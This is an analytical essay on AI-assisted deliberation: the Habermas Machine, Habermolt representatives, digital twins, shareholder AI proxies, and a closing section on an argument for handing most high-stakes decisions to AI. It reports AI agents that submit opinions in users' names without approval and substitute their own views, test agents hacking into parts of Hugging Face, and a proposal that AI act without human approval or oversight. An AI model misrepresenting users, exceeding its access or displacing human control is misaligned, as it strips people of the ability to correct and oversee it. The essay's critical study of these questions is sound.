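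In a dialogue, the reader decides what to leave out by asking questions. An engineer can skip the explanation of how a dam works and go straight to the cost, while her neighbour does the reverse. This could save more attention than any fixed summary, because readers lack different information. But people can ask only about what they suspect. A buyer who wants to build flats won't hear what the deeds say unless he asks or the AI system brings them up.

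### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that tries to write a short statement a divided group can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

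A group, usually of five, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, which averages 65 words. A language model turns these opinions into a set of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model, the reward model, uses each member's written opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system converts these predictions into a ranking for each member and uses the rankings to hold a simulated election.

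The election can use the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting that compares candidates two at a time. Suppose two members rank three statements A, B, C, two others rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so B wins. When the victories form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest win. The Schulze method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when a language model writes the candidates.

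The members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner in private. The machine writes new statements from the members' opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and runs another simulated election. Members rank the revised statements and finally choose between the original winner and the revised winner. A full round takes about 15 minutes.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator. These members were not professional mediators, but they received training and were promised a bonus for good statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative.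 Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

Members preferred the statement revised using the critiques to the original about two thirds of the time. To test whether they did so only because they had worked on it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the new statements came from a machine that hadn't been given the critiques. Members ranked those lower. The critiques also gave minority opinions more influence. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

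Some people changed their minds as well. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity and several other measures. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused the shifts.

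These results are weaker evidence for compression than they look. Five opinions of 65 words come to 325 words, and a statement is about 126, so the compression ratio was only 2.6. The originals would have taken less than two minutes to read. Participants also reported how much they agreed with a statement, which doesn't show whether it led them to the decision they would have made after reading all the opinions. And the machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can get a well-written statement that repeats its errors.

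Other critics object to the machine's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already contains a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of where they still disagree. That is a reasonable defence, but the machine still selects statements for predicted approval, which can favour vague statements over precise ones.

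### Larger groups and group decisions

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes using the machine recursively. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. At 65 words each, the residents' opinions would total 65,000 words, about 500 times the length of a 126-word final statement. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where their point dropped out. The essay calls for real-world tests of the plan and warns that statements written to win the approval of very large groups might be short and bland.

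Even so, the residents would have a lot to do. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, even though AI speeds up the mediator.

An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to the decision test, because its task had a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew only some of the facts, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to combine them to find the best one. In some groups, an AI facilitator that did not know the facts about the candidates summarized the chat, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. Groups with the facilitator chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it.

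This is good evidence that AI can help people reach the decision that the full information supports. It doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries, since the prompts and counterarguments may account for most of the improvement. The groups also left out much of what they knew. Of the six private facts their members held between them about the right candidate, they brought up only 2.3 on average even with an AI facilitator that addressed the whole group, compared with 1.7 without AI.

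People's own impressions may not reveal whether a facilitator helps. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), members of groups dividing money between charities were equally satisfied, and felt about equally heard, whether or not they had an AI facilitator that summarized the discussion.

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a layered document from spoken interviews. An AI interviewer talked to 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about hiring foreign workers. When a user drafts a policy, the system estimates how strongly each interviewee would support it, and the user can click on an interviewee to hear 60 to 90 seconds of that person's own words. The design shows that a summary can link to people's voices as well as to written text. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the voices reported understanding other perspectives better than those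 who saw only the estimates, and they wrote policies that acknowledged more viewpoints. The sample was small, and the first result rests on self-report.

### Help with reflection

A reader may have all the relevant facts and still not know what she wants. Forethought proposes addressing this with reflection scaffolding, an AI coach meant to help people think through hard choices and decide in ways they will still endorse later. The user and the coach first agree on what kind of help the user wants. The coach learns about the user from conversations and, with permission, from journals or a calendar. It does most of its thinking out of sight and lets the user do most of the talking. Occasionally it asks a question, repeats something it has heard or pushes back on a claim that seems wrong. It also tries to separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want".

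Such a coach shortens reading only indirectly. The decision test depends on what the reader cares about, and someone who has worked that out can ask for a much shorter summary. Forethought thinks a moderately useful version shouldn't be hard to build, since many people already use chatbots this way. It worries more that the people who need the coach most, including leaders in governments and AI companies, may be the least willing to use it. It also warns that closely related tools could manipulate people.

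Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI to facilitate democratic deliberation at scale. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, and open consultations let thousands speak but produce little exchange between them. Enríquez and colleagues blame several kinds of "friction": people face too much complex information, they misjudge and distrust their opponents, and online platforms reward the loudest users because outrage sells advertising. AI could prompt people to reflect, combine thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, and each extra participant would add little to the cost.

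They say AI that helps in this way should preserve people's freedom to choose, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal voice and support active citizens without replacing them. They therefore prefer AI that finds agreement among statements people have written, as Polis does, to AI that generates consensus statements, which "risks substituting" for deliberation. By that standard, the Habermas Machine is the riskier kind, although its participants rank and criticise the statements it writes.

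Enríquez and colleagues want AI to make information easier to get at, but they argue that the work of understanding other people's views and revising one's own "cannot be compressed" without losing what makes deliberation valuable. If so, AI can reduce how much people have to read, but the time they need to think will still limit how much faster deliberation can get, as in Amdahl's law. The evidence Enríquez and colleagues give comes mostly from long, well-organised forums, which show that slow deliberation works but not whether faster deliberation would fail. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments shifted their views within about an hour, but the researchers measured those shifts immediately afterwards, and participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds.

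### Whoever writes the summary sets the agenda

An estate agent can sell the factory without lying, by describing the roof, the drains and the price accurately and leaving out the deeds. Whoever summarizes a political question likewise decides which options and objections people will consider, and can steer the result without writing anything false. People who vote on the Habermas Machine's statements choose among candidates that a model wrote, and its designers took no special steps to make those candidates diverse beyond ruling out exact duplicates. Ravi and colleagues mention a similar concern, that using language models with Polis could concentrate the power to interpret what the public thinks. If millions of people relied on one company's model to summarize public questions, whatever that model tended to emphasize would affect all of their decisions at once.

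One reply is to let each side in a dispute appoint its own summarizer, as each side in a trial has its own lawyer, and criticize the other's omissions. If two summarizers each miss a decisive point one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only one time in a hundred. But two models trained on much the same text will often miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller. The reader also has twice as much to read. Another way to avoid a single viewpoint is to publish a short list of statements that represents groups in proportion to their size. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) presents a program that uses language models to write and select such a list.

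If every claim in a summary links to the passage behind it, a reader can catch a misquotation in seconds. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* goes further and proposes extending community notes, the corrections that users of some social networks add to one another's posts, to content anywhere on the internet. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests showing participants in the Habermas Machine the rankings that its reward model predicted for them, so that they can correct the model's mistakes. Links are less useful for catching omissions, because a summary doesn't link to the passages it leaves out.

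Spot checks can catch omissions, because the checker starts from the source. A public body could choose a few decisions at random, pay a panel of citizens to read all the material and see whether the panel decides differently from people who read the summary. That would apply the decision test directly, and it would give the summarizer a reason to be careful with every case, as long as the summarizer didn't know which ones the panel would examine. Each panel member would need about seven hours to read 100,000 words but about four months to read 10 million, so in practice the panel would have to read a sample of the larger text. If it read a random 1%, it would have about a 1% chance of seeing the sentence about the deeds.

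## The case for trusted proxies and the evidence on their faithfulness

The public could let a panel of citizens who read all the material make the decision, not just check a summary. Juries already work this way. A dozen people hear weeks of evidence, and everyone else accepts the verdict without reading a transcript. Citizens' assemblies do much the same for policy questions, though they usually only advise. Members of parliament vote on bills that few of their voters will read, and people who invest through funds let the fund managers vote at company meetings. People in these arrangements endorse the delegation rather than each decision, so one endorsement can cover hundreds of decisions.

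Delegation asks people to judge who would represent them well, and they may be fairly good at that. A voter who couldn't assess a 900-page bill may still know which of two candidates shares her priorities. She also keeps a real ability to refuse, because she can dismiss her proxy. The proxy can read all of the material, so nobody has to shorten it.

Human proxies, however, read no faster than the people they represent. An AI representative, or digital twin, is an AI proxy built from one person's stated views, and it doesn't have that limit. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving one to every citizen, an idea he calls augmented democracy. Political parties bundle their policies, so anyone who wants a party's tax plans has to take its transport plans too. An AI representative could vote on each policy separately without taking up its owner's time.

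### When delegation saves attention

Delegation saves attention if choosing and checking the proxy, plus the expected cost of its mistakes, comes to less than the cost of deciding oneself. For n similar decisions, this condition is:

S + k × d + n × e × m < n × d

S is the time a person takes to choose and instruct the proxy, and d is the time one decision takes. She checks k of the proxy's decisions by working through them herself. The share of decisions the proxy gets wrong is e, and m is the number of hours she would give to avoid one mistake. Strictly, e should count only the proxy's mistakes in excess of those she would make herself.

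Suppose a resident faces 200 local decisions a year and needs three hours for each, or 600 hours. She instead spends 10 hours choosing and instructing a proxy and 30 hours checking ten of its decisions. The proxy gets 10% wrong, and she would give five hours to avoid each of those 20 mistakes, so they count as another 100 hours. The total is 140 hours, which is 460 fewer than if she made every decision herself.

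She would break even if each mistake were as bad as losing 28 hours. She would lose time by delegating a single three-hour decision, because instructing the proxy takes ten hours. Delegation works better for many small decisions than for a few momentous ones. If she would give 10,000 hours to get one irreversible vote right, a 10% chance of error on that vote is an expected loss of 1,000 hours, more than the whole year's work. She should decide that one herself and delegate the other 199.

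A proxy can also hand back the decisions it is least sure about. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes digital twins of online workers that answer only when confident and leave the rest to the worker. Its designers tried the system with 88 people. If handing back 20 votes halved the mistakes made by the resident's proxy, she would spend 60 more hours deciding and avoid ten mistakes. That is worth doing only if avoiding a mistake is worth more than six hours of her time.

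### How Habermolt works

*Habermolt* (May 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI representatives deliberate for their users. A new user's representative first interviews her and saves what seems worth keeping to its memory, a text document that she can edit. The representative draws on this memory in every later deliberation.

She then chooses how often the representative looks for new deliberations. Each time, it joins the open ones for which its notes seem sufficient. It writes a short opinion in her name without consulting her. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.

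Each representative can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose a shared statement if an important position is missing. The representatives rank all the proposed statements, and the platform picks the winner using the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses. Deliberations have no fixed end. When a representative adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. The other representatives can move it up or down later.

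Once a week the user receives an email about one action her representative has taken. An AI judge scores the actions she hasn't reviewed and picks the one most likely to misrepresent her. The email links to a page where she can edit the opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. The opinion and the ranking count as soon as the representative submits them, without her approval, so the platform in effect treats her silence as consent.

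By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 representatives and 2,404 opinions. Its designers had no direct measure of faithfulness, so they looked at how much the opinions within a deliberation differed. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Opinions from representatives that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, were about as similar, at 0.747.

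The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Still, the most likely explanation is that the models filled the gaps in their notes with their own opinions.

The designers also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using two AI models as judges in place of the users. The judges usually preferred Habermolt's statement to one that a single model wrote in one go (in 62% of clear verdicts for one judge and 93% for the other). But they found it vague, rating it 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on it. A statement from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether that more specific statement represented the users, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more faithful.

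Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a representative on the site, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but nobody asked them. The designers conclude that users can make corrections but hardly any do.

### How well AI representatives predict people's choices

*Habermolt* mentions a stricter standard, proposed by Jarrett and colleagues, under which a representative is faithful if it leads the group to the outcome the group would have reached had the person taken part. This standard applies the decision test for summaries to proxies. Most experiments have run a simpler test of whether the AI gives the same answers as the person.

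*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reprints and extends an early political test that Gudiño-Rosero first published in 2024 with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning.

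The best model correctly predicted 76.7% of the choices and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They also predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where party loyalty doesn't help. At the best model's error rate of about 23%, the resident with 200 decisions would spend or lose about 270 hours instead of 140, still less than half of the 600 she would need to decide everything herself.

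However, all six models were more accurate for left-wing voters than for conservatives, and for graduates than for people without a degree. Some models often changed their answer when the same two policies appeared in the opposite order. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better.

A much larger study gives less reason for confidence. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of Americans from their answers to 500 questions, which took each person almost two and a half hours. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, with 164 outcomes specified in advance. The twins scored 75% on a measure of accuracy that gives partial credit for close answers, so even random answers scored 63%. In an earlier study with other tasks, people who answered the same questions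 twice scored 82% on this measure when their second answers were compared with their first.

Twins that had only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, were about as accurate as those with all 500 answers. The extra answers did make twins more likely to reflect differences between people, such as one person being more willing than another to share an article. Even so, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The twins did worse on politics than on social questions and personality, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

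The comparison with demographic twins matters more than the 75% figure to someone deciding whether to trust a digital twin. She may spend hours explaining herself and still get a proxy that votes much as it would for anyone of her age, income and party.

*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a test of how well a model predicts the answers of a group rather than an individual. The test uses CIP's surveys of thousands of people around the world. The tester gives the model a demographic profile, such as young women in American cities, and that group's answers to earlier questions. The model then predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question, and the tester compares the predictions with the real shares. CIP has not yet published scores.

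A model could pass this test and still be a poor proxy for any one person. Suppose 60% of a group favours a policy. If the model gives each member's twin a 60% chance of voting yes, the group total will be almost exactly right, but on average the twins will vote the same way as their owners only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues also tried to represent whole parties. They built AI versions of 138 Swiss lawmakers from two decades of votes and speeches. Each party's AI lawmakers then drafted joint statements on twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The researchers compared these drafts with the parties' own press releases and counted how many of each party's internal factions would find their views represented. The AI statements clearly did better on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for The Centre, but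 on only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

The same AI lawmakers supplied the views and judged the results, so the comparison depends on how faithful they were to the real lawmakers. As a check, the researchers rated the press releases again using the real lawmakers' speeches on the same proposals. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.68 for the left-wing Social Democrats but 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, so the AI represented the left better than the right, as it did in Brazil.

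### Why independent errors cancel and shared errors don't

Inaccurate proxies can still produce the right collective decision. Suppose 10,000 people vote on a proposal, with 6,000 in favour and 4,000 against, and a quarter of their proxies vote the wrong way. If the error rate is the same on both sides, about 1,500 supporters and 1,000 opponents have their votes miscast, and the proposal still passes by 5,500 to 4,500. Chance would typically shift the number of votes in favour by only about 43.

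Now suppose individual accuracy is still 75%, but every mistake is a vote against the proposal. Then 2,500 supporters' proxies vote no, and the proposal fails by 6,500 to 3,500.

In statistics, the expected squared error of an average over n proxies is:

b² + s²/n

Here b is the error all the proxies share, and s is the typical size of the independent error each one adds. Using more proxies shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged.

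Peng and colleagues' results suggest that b is large. On a typical outcome, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations, about a third of the usual spread between people. The researchers calculate that this made the twins' average about as accurate as a survey of ten real people. DAPLab, a Columbia University research lab that worked on the study, describes one shared error as a "blue-shift", in which richer descriptions of people pushed the simulated results in a progressive direction. In the Brazilian study, a majority vote among the models predicted no better than single models, which suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

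The most extensive test of AI voters so far looks more encouraging. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created more than 50,000 AI voters from real people's profiles and ran them through 363 elections. Some reproduced the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and others a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau. In the Aarau vote, 1,703 residents divided 50,000 francs among 33 local projects (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*).

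In the American elections, which had only two options, the AI voters' choices matched those of the real voters 84.5% of the time. The match was only 5.7% in the actual Aarau vote and 28% in a survey held before it. The AI voters were also less consistent than people when Majumdar and colleagues changed the form of the ballot, for example from approving projects to giving them points. People's choices were 97% consistent across ballot forms, compared with 71% to 76% for four AI models.

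In Aarau, the AI voters matched the real voters much more closely in their collective results than in their individual ones, especially under equal shares, the rule the town used. This rule divides the budget equally among the voters, about 29 francs each, and a voter's share can pay only for projects she supports. A project wins if its supporters can cover its cost between them. Under this rule and a similar one, the AI voters' winners matched the real ones by about 70%. The match was considerably lower under the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

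Cancelling errors may explain some of this, but the voting rule explains much of it. Under equal shares, cheap projects need so few supporters that they win with almost any set of ballots. Majumdar and colleagues report that if 80% of the real voters stay at home and nobody replaces them, 84% of the winners remain the same. That isn't quite the same measure as the 70%, but it shows that an unchanged result proves little about how faithful the proxies are.

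Majumdar and colleagues think AI proxies are most promising as stand-ins for people who want to vote but tend not to because they lack digital skills, interest in politics or trust in institutions. When such people abstain, projects that would have won can lose. In one simulation, AI proxies for 94 of 126 disengaged voters repaired up to 50% more of this damage than proxies for randomly chosen voters did. The researchers don't recommend using proxies for people who abstain on purpose.

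A resident of Aarau whose proxy filled in a ballot quite unlike the one she would have cast might not mind if the right projects won, but she couldn't call the ballot her own view. If she cares mainly about the result, she could get the same benefit from a good random sample of residents, who could also deliberate.

### What shareholders' proxies show

For decades, shareholders have had too many votes and too little time. Companies put hundreds of shareholder proposals to a vote each year, and most small investors ignore them because their few shares almost never change the result. Many own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. The managers rely on proxy advisers, firms that study the proposals and recommend how to vote. Some funds follow the recommendations automatically, a practice known as robo-voting.

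This easily meets the delegation condition for the fund. A fund with shares in 3,000 companies that each hold ten votes a year has 30,000 votes to cast. At half an hour each, that is 15,000 hours, and an adviser can do the work once for many clients. But a saver who picked the fund for its low fees hasn't endorsed the adviser and may not know that it exists. Robo-voting also spreads an adviser's mistake to every fund that follows it. If a hundred funds each studied a merger for themselves, some might notice a problem that others missed.

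*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to give savers more say. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest fund managers, let some investors choose among ready-made voting policies, such as one that emphasises the environment or one designed for a religious group. In Vanguard's pilot programme, only 2% of eligible investors took up the offer. The second is a proposed "investor assembly" of about 150 randomly chosen shareholders, who would deliberate and write guidelines for the fund.

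Fulay and colleagues' own proposal is an AI representative for each investor. The investor answers questions about her background and views, some of them in her own words, and updates her answers from time to time. For each proposal, a language model estimates the probability that she would support it. The fund adds up these probabilities, giving each investor a weight equal to her share of the money:

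support = Σ v<sub>i</sub> × π<sub>i</sub>

Here v<sub>i</sub> is investor i's share of the fund and π<sub>i</sub> is the estimated probability. The fund could then split its votes in proportion to the support or cast them all with the majority. The representative would tell the investor how it voted and why, and she could correct it.

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether the fund should first round each probability to a yes or a no, but rounding could reverse a result. If three investors own 45%, 35% and 20% of a fund and their estimated probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, support is 62.5% without rounding. It falls to 45% with rounding, because only the first investor counts as a yes.

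Nobody has yet tried the scheme in a real fund. Fulay and colleagues point out that the law is unclear on who is responsible for a wrongly cast vote, and that investors might lose interest and understanding if a machine votes for them. They add that small investors have little to lose, because most don't vote now. This argument is fair for funds, where the alternative to an AI representative is usually a manager who doesn't know the investor's views. It is weaker for a national election, where most people do vote.

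### Views that would have changed

A proxy built from someone's present views can miss how those views would change if she deliberated. In the British online assembly that used the Habermas Machine, support for reducing the number of prisoners grew as the members deliberated. AI representatives built from the members' opening views would have reported the earlier, lower support, even if they represented those views faithfully.

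The Swiss experiment had this limit by design. The AI lawmakers' positions stayed fixed while the mediator looked for wording that more of them could accept. On Habermolt, representatives can revise their rankings, but they do so without their users present. A user might change her mind if she later reads the winning statement. The platform can't distinguish edits that reflect a change of mind from edits that correct a mistake, and its designers consider it an open question whether deliberation by proxy can change people's views at all.

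Fulay and colleagues suggest that better models could predict how an investor would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. The proxy would then be less like a delegate, who follows instructions, and more like a trustee, who uses judgment on another person's behalf. Its votes would also be much harder to check. If it votes against her stated view because she "would have" changed her mind, she can find out whether that is true only by doing the reading she delegated.

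Researchers could at least test such predictions on a sample by building AI representatives for the members of a citizens' assembly before it meets and checking whether the representatives predict the members' final votes. Until someone does that, a representative that predicts its owner would change her mind should show her the argument instead of casting the vote. This takes some of her attention, but only on questions where her instructions differ from the view she would probably hold after considering the matter.

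### What people tell their own proxies

People may also have reasons not to tell a proxy the whole truth. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) analyses this with a mathematical model of two people who make a joint decision through AI representatives. Each person's preference is a point on a line. Each AI starts from a default guess about people in general and moves its estimate towards the person's real preference as she reveals more. Revealing more takes more effort, and revealing everything would take unlimited effort. The joint decision is the average of the two AIs' estimates.

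The following example uses the formulas from Chen and colleagues' simulations. Suppose the default is 0 and two friends both want 3. Each does best by revealing two thirds of the relevant information, so both representatives report 2, and the decision is 2. Although the friends agree completely, they don't get what they want, because each leaves some of the explaining to the other. If instead one wants 3 and the other wants −3, each reveals eight ninths to stop the other from pulling the decision away. The decision is then 0, the same compromise they would have reached in person.

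Chen and colleagues derive a delegation condition from the model. AI representatives leave the pair better off overall if

C ≥ g² + a

where C is what deciding in person costs each of them, g is the distance between the proxies' decision and the one they would have made in person, and a is the average effort of instructing a proxy. For the friends who agree, g is 1 and a is about 1.1, so deciding in person must cost at least 2.1. For the friends who disagree, g is 0 but a is about 2.2. As in the resident's case, proxies pay off only when deciding for oneself is expensive enough.

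The model covers how much people reveal but not whether they lie, and lying can help someone get what they want when a group takes the average. If one friend wants 3 and the other wants 0, they would settle on 1.5 in person. But if the first friend tells her proxy that she wants 6, the average becomes 3, which is what she wanted. In larger groups, taking the median instead of the average removes this incentive. If three people want 0, 1 and 3, the median is 1, and the third person can't raise it by asking for more. But many real decisions don't fit on a single line. People also have a reason not to lie to a proxy such as Habermolt's. It uses the same notes in every deliberation, so an exaggeration that helps them on one question may misrepresent them on the next.

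Gudiño-Rosero found that participants can also manipulate an AI-written consensus statement through the text they submit, most easily when the group is evenly divided. Defences reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Withdrawing consent

Someone who has endorsed a proxy, but not each of its decisions, must be able to withdraw that endorsement. Voters can remove a member of parliament at the next election, and the next parliament can repeal most of what the last one did. Habermolt is quicker in one respect, because a user can withdraw an opinion at any time and the platform immediately recalculates the result.

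Correcting a misunderstanding is harder. If a user corrects notes that misstate her view of nuclear power, her representative will use the new version from then on. But the opinions it has already submitted don't change, so she has to find and correct each one herself. This takes more work the more the representative has done for her. Habermolt's designers propose dividing the notes into separate entries and recording which opinions each entry influenced, so that correcting an entry could also update those opinions.

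Even then, people have to correct an error before anyone acts on the result. Once a town has spent the money or a company has completed the merger, withdrawing an opinion changes only the record. Errors shared by many proxies are harder to correct, because one person's withdrawal rarely changes the outcome and thousands of people would have to notice the same mistake in time. A waiting period before any irreversible step would give them time, provided they hear about the vote and enough of them check what their proxies did. We can't assume that will happen, since so few of Habermolt's users have ever revised an opinion.

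## The case for handing decisions to AI

People who use a proxy can still dismiss it. Handoff goes further. AI systems would make most high-stakes decisions without needing people to approve each one or follow the reasons for it, so human attention would no longer limit the pace of deliberation.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that humanity should aim to hand decisions to AIs that think carefully about moral arguments and change their priorities when they find good ones. Its author, a utilitarian blogger who uses that pen name, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which published it as a personal guest post. He thinks people should worry about handing off to the wrong AI, not about handoff itself. The wrong AI might maximise profit without any moral aims, or it might permanently fix the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century.

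### Virtue, intelligence and speed

His first reason for handoff is virtue. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, but developers can train AI with moral aims, so he sees no comparable limit on how compassionate or scrupulous it could become. He already finds AI models nicer and more reflective than people. He suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough to do the job. But how a model behaves in conversation is weak evidence of how it would use power. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

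Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI to become much more intelligent than people, which would help with hard practical problems, such as sharing out the resources of space without wasting them on competition. He thinks it would also help with hard moral problems, such as how to value a population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. Take a billion lives with a welfare of 1 each and a threshold of 2. They are worth plus 1 billion under totalism and minus 1 billion under the critical-level theory (1 billion × (1 − 2)). Philosophers disagree about whether a civilisation that filled space with such lives would have done something wonderful or made a terrible mistake.

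He doubts that people would settle such questions, or act on the answers if AI supplied them. He wants reflective AI to find and follow objective moral truths if they exist, and otherwise to follow a compromise among the views people would reach after ideal reflection, weighted like the parties in a parliament. He guesses that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steers by moral values would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Together, these guesses put the unsteered future below 1% of the best one. Christiano guessed a much smaller loss, with bad deliberation reducing the future's value by a fifth. Neither man has data, but the case for handing decisions to AI is much more urgent if the 1% figure is right.

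The third reason is that some threats may require a response faster than any person can decide, as in the compressed Cuban Missile Crisis. This is a good reason to let AI handle certain emergencies, but not to let it settle questions in population ethics, which can usually wait.

### Six conditions for handing off

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand most decisions to today's models. He lists six things people should look for first.

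| Condition | What he would look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden motives, either from good behaviour when it had the chance to misbehave or from studying its inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and skill that professional philosophers rate above that of the best people |
| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to new evidence |
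| Coherence | Preferences that stay fairly stable and change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough for the decisions in question, and immense superiority before it takes over most of them |
| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period of advising people on high-stakes ones |

He expects decisions to pass to AI over time, perhaps as it improves. He also suggests giving political rights to digital minds, which could become numerous enough to make nearly all decisions. Even a gradual handoff would include some distinct steps, such as giving AI control of the legal system, and people could check the conditions before each one. If handoff comes early, he wants a legal way to reverse it, similar to a constitutional convention.

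To prevent a company or government from using handoff to seize power, he suggests an international AI project, or a rule that models from rival companies must agree on a plan before it goes ahead. But rival models may share the same errors. Whoever can retrain a trusted model could also change its values after the handoff, and a legal right to take back control is of little use if people no longer have the means to enforce it.

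### Would handoff disenfranchise people?

Under handoff, most people would lose their say in the largest decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people might disenfranchise far more beings if they stay in charge. He expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, and he thinks people could easily deny them rights or let them suffer on an enormous scale. If so, giving AI more power would reduce total disenfranchisement. The argument depends on digital minds having experiences, which is uncertain. Giving digital minds votes also creates a practical problem, because a company could create a million extra votes by copying one mind a million times.

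He also proposes a compromise in which people keep full control of the solar system while AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. Most people have no strong wishes about distant galaxies, so they would lose little they care about. This is his best reply, though people would still have to trust AI systems far more powerful than themselves to keep the bargain.

He also replies that a say in decisions may be valuable only because it leads to good results. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives, children can't vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. The comparisons are imperfect, because voters can dismiss their representatives and children get the vote when they grow up.

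Finally, he argues that the stakes outweigh any loss of democratic control. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) times as many digital minds as people, and concludes that handoff would benefit at least billions of beings for each person it disenfranchised. He doesn't say how likely handoff is to help them, but on these numbers a chance of one in a million would be enough (10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup>). The same arithmetic counts against handoff if it adds a one-in-a-million chance that a badly designed AI mistreats all those minds. Large stakes are a reason to choose the safer option, but we can't tell from their size which option that is.

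### A human veto

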